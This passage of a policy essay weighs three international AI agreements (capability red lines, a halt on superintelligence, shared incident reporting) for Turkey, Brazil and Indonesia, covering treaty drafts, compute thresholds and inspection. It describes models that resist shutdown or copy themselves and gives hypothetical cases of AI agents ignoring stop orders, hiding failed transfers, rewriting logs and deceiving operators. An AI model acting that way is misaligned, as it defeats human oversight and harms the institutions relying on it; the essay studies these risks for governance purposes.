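Fifty-six per cent of the prohibitions include no way to detect a breach, and most of the rest rely on the regulated company to monitor itself. A ban on deepfakes can still work under these conditions because victims complain, but people don't complain that a model is merely able to deceive, so someone has to check for that ability. Detection mechanisms are missing most often from absolute bans, the form closest to a red line, where 27 of 39 have none.

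Rules on reporting serious incidents are even sparser. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs four elements: somebody to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Only three provisions in the sample have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is the 72-hour rule for Brazil's courts. No country in the sample has a binding duty to report a near miss.

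Turkey and Indonesia are outside the sample, but their officials' plans would not fill these gaps. The Turkish ministry wants to assess systems by their use, and Indonesia's promised regulations seem to take much the same approach.

### Red lines on capabilities

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both non-profits, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including AI Safety Turkey and Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat who once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

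The organisers don't endorse a particular list of prohibitions, but they give examples. Governments could prohibit certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. They could also prohibit models that copy themselves without human authorisation, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or cannot be shut down immediately when people lose control of them. The organisers held six workshops, with participants from Brazil, India and other countries, and report that the same six subjects came up each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety.

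By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. The organisers had hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse some initial red lines and that the UN dialogue in Geneva would define a set of them, but neither did. Their last option for 2026 is a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement that opens negotiations.

Other leaders have taken up parts of the idea. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month Finland and Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*). The leaders want mandatory testing and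 possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Mandatory testing is weaker than a red line because a government can require a test without deciding which result would keep a model off the market.

The organisers of the Global Call imagine a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced models, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. Turkey, Brazil and Indonesia would give up almost nothing by banning the development of a dangerous model, because no company there is close to building one. Banning deployment would be harder. If inspectors found that an American model breached the treaty's limits, Brazil would have to order hospitals and banks that had come to rely on it to stop using it.

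Autonomous weapons would be a further obstacle to Turkey joining a binding agreement, because its case for national autonomy rests partly on drones. Brazil's bill bans such weapons but has an exemption for national defence, and Turkey would probably ask for the same one.

Brazil's Bill 2338 is the most usable draft law. It would let the authorities suspend an AI system, and deputies could add biological weapons to its list of prohibited uses. A model that resists shutdown fits that list less well, because the list covers what people do with AI. Turkey would need the legislation that its ministry has postponed. Indonesia would need a statute for any criminal penalties, and the AI bill proposed for 2027 is the most likely place for them.

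In return, all three would want to see the test results, have their own people on the inspecting body, and get time to replace a model before a ban took effect. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the UN General Assembly in September that countries must be able to audit models rather than depend on "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Turkish ministry's definition of digital sovereignty also requires that systems be open to audit.

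Suppose the three governments sign a treaty banning models that can't be shut down once people lose control of them. An American company shows that it can switch off every copy of its model within a minute. The company has complied, and a researcher who worries about misalignment is satisfied. But a Turkish official may conclude that the treaty has approved foreign control of an off switch for Turkish public services, which is what Turkey feared.

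Brazilian regulators would look for harm to rights, and might find no breach if a model resisted shutdown during testing but hurt nobody. Indonesian officials might check that a person at the bank approved each important transfer. Each government could then truthfully report compliance while the same faulty model stayed on sale in its country. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on a common test that specifies who gives the order to stop, how quickly the system must obey, and what counts as resistance. No existing text provides one; Indian, Emirati, Australian and European documents describe loss of control differently.

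The organisers point to the Mine Ban Treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can make binding law without the largest military powers. The precedent is better evidence that a red-lines treaty could be negotiated than that it would be effective. Countries that joined the mine ban had their own mines to destroy, whereas a red-lines treaty without the United States or China would cover almost none of the models it was written for. Its members could still refuse to buy those models, so its effect would depend on the size of their combined market.

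### A halt on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much more drastic treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and believe that AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task would probably escape control and could kill everyone. Their treaty would stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI that is safe.

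The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Because better algorithms could get around a limit on computing, the treaty would also restrict research towards superintelligence.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performed about 10^15 operations a second, 16 chips would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rules only slowly. Against governments that refused to cooperate, the coalition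 could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort it could disrupt their AI projects.

The draft agreement depends on countries like Turkey more than its two-member council suggests. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A country with cheap power, a large data centre and no inspectors would be an obvious place to continue development.

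Turkey's action plan includes at least one gigawatt of data centres, enough for several hundred thousand chips of this kind. All of them would be monitored, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. A Turkish language model could also reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations long before it became remarkable. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit.

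American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, while latecomers could not train an equivalent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divided states that had nuclear weapons from states that promised not to get them. Brazil stayed out until 1998, partly because it thought the division unfair. BRICS leaders, including those of Brazil and Indonesia, have already objected to the idea of a few actors holding the most advanced AI, and the draft would initially let two governments decide who may build it.

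None of the three countries has an obvious domestic rule that could implement a halt. Brazil's bill has no computing threshold. Turkey could make inspections a condition of the incentives it offers data-centre investors, and any of the three could register imported chips at customs. But capping training or banning a line of research would need a new law.

Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Turkey, Brazil and Indonesia would probably want that access as a right, with a vote on the council and protection from being cut off over an unrelated dispute. Without these terms, they would be giving the two suppliers a legal reason to monitor and sanction them. Sanctions and export controls are among the dangers that SETA, the Turkish think tank, wants AI policy to guard against.

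Inspection is technically possible but intrusive. In their survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most ways of checking such an agreement needed years of research. But inspectors could count chips and install cameras straight away, and such access could often replace the missing technology. They also noted that verification gets easier when few countries have the chips. But the countries studied here want more chips of their own, and each one that gets them becomes another government whose consent the inspectors need.

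Different ideas of "control" would cause less day-to-day trouble here than under a red line, because an operation means the same thing in Ankara and Jakarta. Governments could also join for different reasons. Scher and colleagues expect some with no interest in misalignment to support a halt because they fear unemployment or war.

Problems would arise when somebody proposed ending the halt, because the council would have to decide whether developers could now build superintelligence safely. If Indonesia took "control" to mean that people supervise each important decision, it might accept a system that could deceive its human approver. Turkey might vote to end the halt once it had a guaranteed share in the project. A Brazilian court could cause problems much earlier if it required the government to show whose rights an illegal training run had violated before shutting down a laboratory.

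Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reported. A halt that depends on American leadership is therefore impossible for now.

### Shared incident reporting

Under a third kind of agreement, governments would tell one another when an AI system did something dangerous, and companies would have to tell governments, but nothing would be forbidden. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal includes shared reporting, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In Paris on 9 November, governments and some of the largest AI companies promised to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety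 Push*, 2026).

Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Participants wanted frontier models kept under human control. They also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. A treaty could give time on these chips to countries that report their incidents.

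The benefit is easiest to see when institutions in different countries use the same model. A hospital assistant in Ankara might ignore an instruction to stop, a bank's agent in Jakarta might hide a failed transfer, and a benefits system in São Paulo might rewrite its own log. Each institution would see one odd fault and fix it, but someone who read all three reports would suspect the shared model. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the jurisdictions they studied that was responsible for combining such reports.

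Turkey, Brazil and Indonesia would have to admit failures in their own banks and ministries to foreign governments, which might include rivals. They would probably exclude military systems. Companies would also hesitate to report if doing so could lead to a fine, so the parties might rule out penalties for those that report, as the Indian guidelines propose. However, the duty to report would then be hard to enforce.

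Brazil, Turkey and Indonesia each have something on which to build incident reporting. Brazil's Bill 2338 includes a duty to report serious incidents, and the Brazilian courts' rule is already in force. Turkey's Cyber Security Directorate and Indonesia's BSSN could receive reports, and Indonesian legislators could make AI incidents a trigger for reporting in their cybersecurity bill. If a country uses an existing reporting channel, the old triggers still apply unless someone changes them. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority changed its triggers by telling banks and others to file a report when their suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

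These governments would mainly want warnings about foreign models, where most of the information is. Australia learned of the breach of its Medicare portal three months late, and a reporting treaty would aim to prevent such delays. If the United States did not join, the countries where its companies sell could still bind them. The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to its AI Office, which can investigate a model and restrict its sale. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal for other countries to share their incident records with that office, though the EU, as the richer partner, might then set the agenda.

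If the treaty simply told governments to report a "loss of control", Turkey might report that an American company had suspended a cloud service, which is not what the drafters had in mind. Governments might also miss incidents that the drafters wanted reported. Indonesia's cyber agency might treat a break-in by an unsupervised AI agent as an ordinary attack, and Brazilian regulators might wait until an incident had harmed somebody's rights.

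This is easier to repair than a dispute over a red line. Drafters could leave the word "control" out of the reporting form and ask whether the system took an important action without instructions, whether it stopped when told to, and whether it concealed anything. A separate question could cover whether a supplier had cut off the service. That question would give Turkey and Indonesia a reason to join, especially if the treaty also required notice before a supplier withdrew a model from essential services.

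Notification comes after the fact, so it would do nothing about a first incident that was irreversible. It also depends on people noticing the incident, and a system that deceives its operators well enough will not appear in their reports.

| | Capability red lines | Halt on superintelligence | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thing to accept | withdrawing a foreign model that fails a test | inspectors in data centres and a cap on training | telling other governments about failures at home |
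| Turkey's likely vehicle | a law that the ministry has yet to propose | conditions on data-centre incentives, then a new law | the Cyber Security Directorate |
| Brazil's likely vehicle | the prohibited uses and suspension power in Bill 2338 | a new law | Bill 2338 and the courts' 72-hour rule |
| Indonesia's likely vehicle | the AI bill proposed for 2027 | a new law | BSSN and the cybersecurity bill |
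| Likely price | test results and time to replace a model | guaranteed computing power and a vote | early warnings and notice before a cut-off |
| Where the meaning of "control" matters most | deciding who must be able to switch a model off | deciding when the halt can end | deciding which incidents to report |

Of the three measures, incident reporting requires the least from these governments and best fits the institutions they already have. It would also produce some of the evidence negotiators need to set a threshold for a red line. The halt would do the most to prevent loss of control if it worked, but it is also the measure that Turkey, Brazil and Indonesia have the most reasons to refuse.

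### Whether anyone has to listen

Leicht, the Carnegie fellow who thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain American developers, would expect little from any of this. Schwab and colleagues summarise his view as being that no international agreement can bind a US government that treats sovereignty over AI development as a strategic imperative. Trump's speech supports this view. The objection applies less to incident reporting, because a company can agree to share warnings even when its government has signed nothing, as the Paris promise shows.

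A country can also set rules for companies that sell to it, but those rules may have little effect elsewhere. After the EU passed its data protection law, many companies changed their systems worldwide because running two versions was expensive. Schwab and colleagues note that an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. If Brazil required developers to document risks, they might therefore produce that documentation only for Brazil. A rule that requires changes to the model itself is more likely to affect other countries, because building a separate model for each market is expensive. That favours capability red lines, provided the countries behind them are too large a market to abandon.

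Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about another kind of influence. Nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how a large model reaches its output, so Tran argues that the United States and China can't easily check each other's claims about their models, and that trust has to come from institutions that audit and certify. Drug regulators work in a similar way, approving drugs based on trials and monitoring even when nobody fully understands how a drug works. Tran suggests that a technically capable country on good terms with both powers, such as South Korea, Singapore or India, could do the certifying.

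Turkey and Brazil have relevant inspection experience outside AI. From 2022 to 2023, Turkish inspectors in Istanbul worked with Russian, Ukrainian and UN colleagues to check ships carrying Ukrainian grain. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency since 1991. But the grain deal ended when Russia left it, and brokers can't do much if a great power doesn't want a deal.

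Certifying a model is also harder than counting sacks or weighing uranium. Most of the safety institutes in Schwab and colleagues' sample can test models but have no power to act on the results, and Turkey and Indonesia would first have to build comparable expertise. Tran treats ambiguity as an asset, because a state that delays and hedges keeps its options open with both sides. This may be good diplomacy, but a certifier has to state exactly what it has certified. If an inspector in Jakarta passed an American model because a person approves its decisions, a developer in China still wouldn't know whether the model resists shutdown.

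According to Schwab and colleagues, the British think tank Chatham House sees three obstacles to meaningful coordination: private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry between the great powers rules out binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce anything. It expects coordination to become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

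This has some historical support. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union had been slow to disclose. They could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The claim is hard to test, though, because when an incident doesn't lead to a treaty, anyone can say it wasn't serious enough.

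The incidents of 2026 crossed borders and have so far had a smaller effect. Near the start of their appeal, the Finnish and Norwegian leaders mentioned AI systems that get round testing safeguards. The promises in Paris and the requests in Bridgetown followed within about two months. None of these is binding. Guterres has since asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

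A larger crisis could also divide countries. Like the Fable block, a disaster caused by an American agent might strengthen the case for national autonomy, and Turkey might build more of its own models before accepting any inspectors. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing beforehand on a reporting form and a shutdown test. They need neither a crisis nor American consent to do so. Guterres wants member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks by about November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so the work will fall to his successor.
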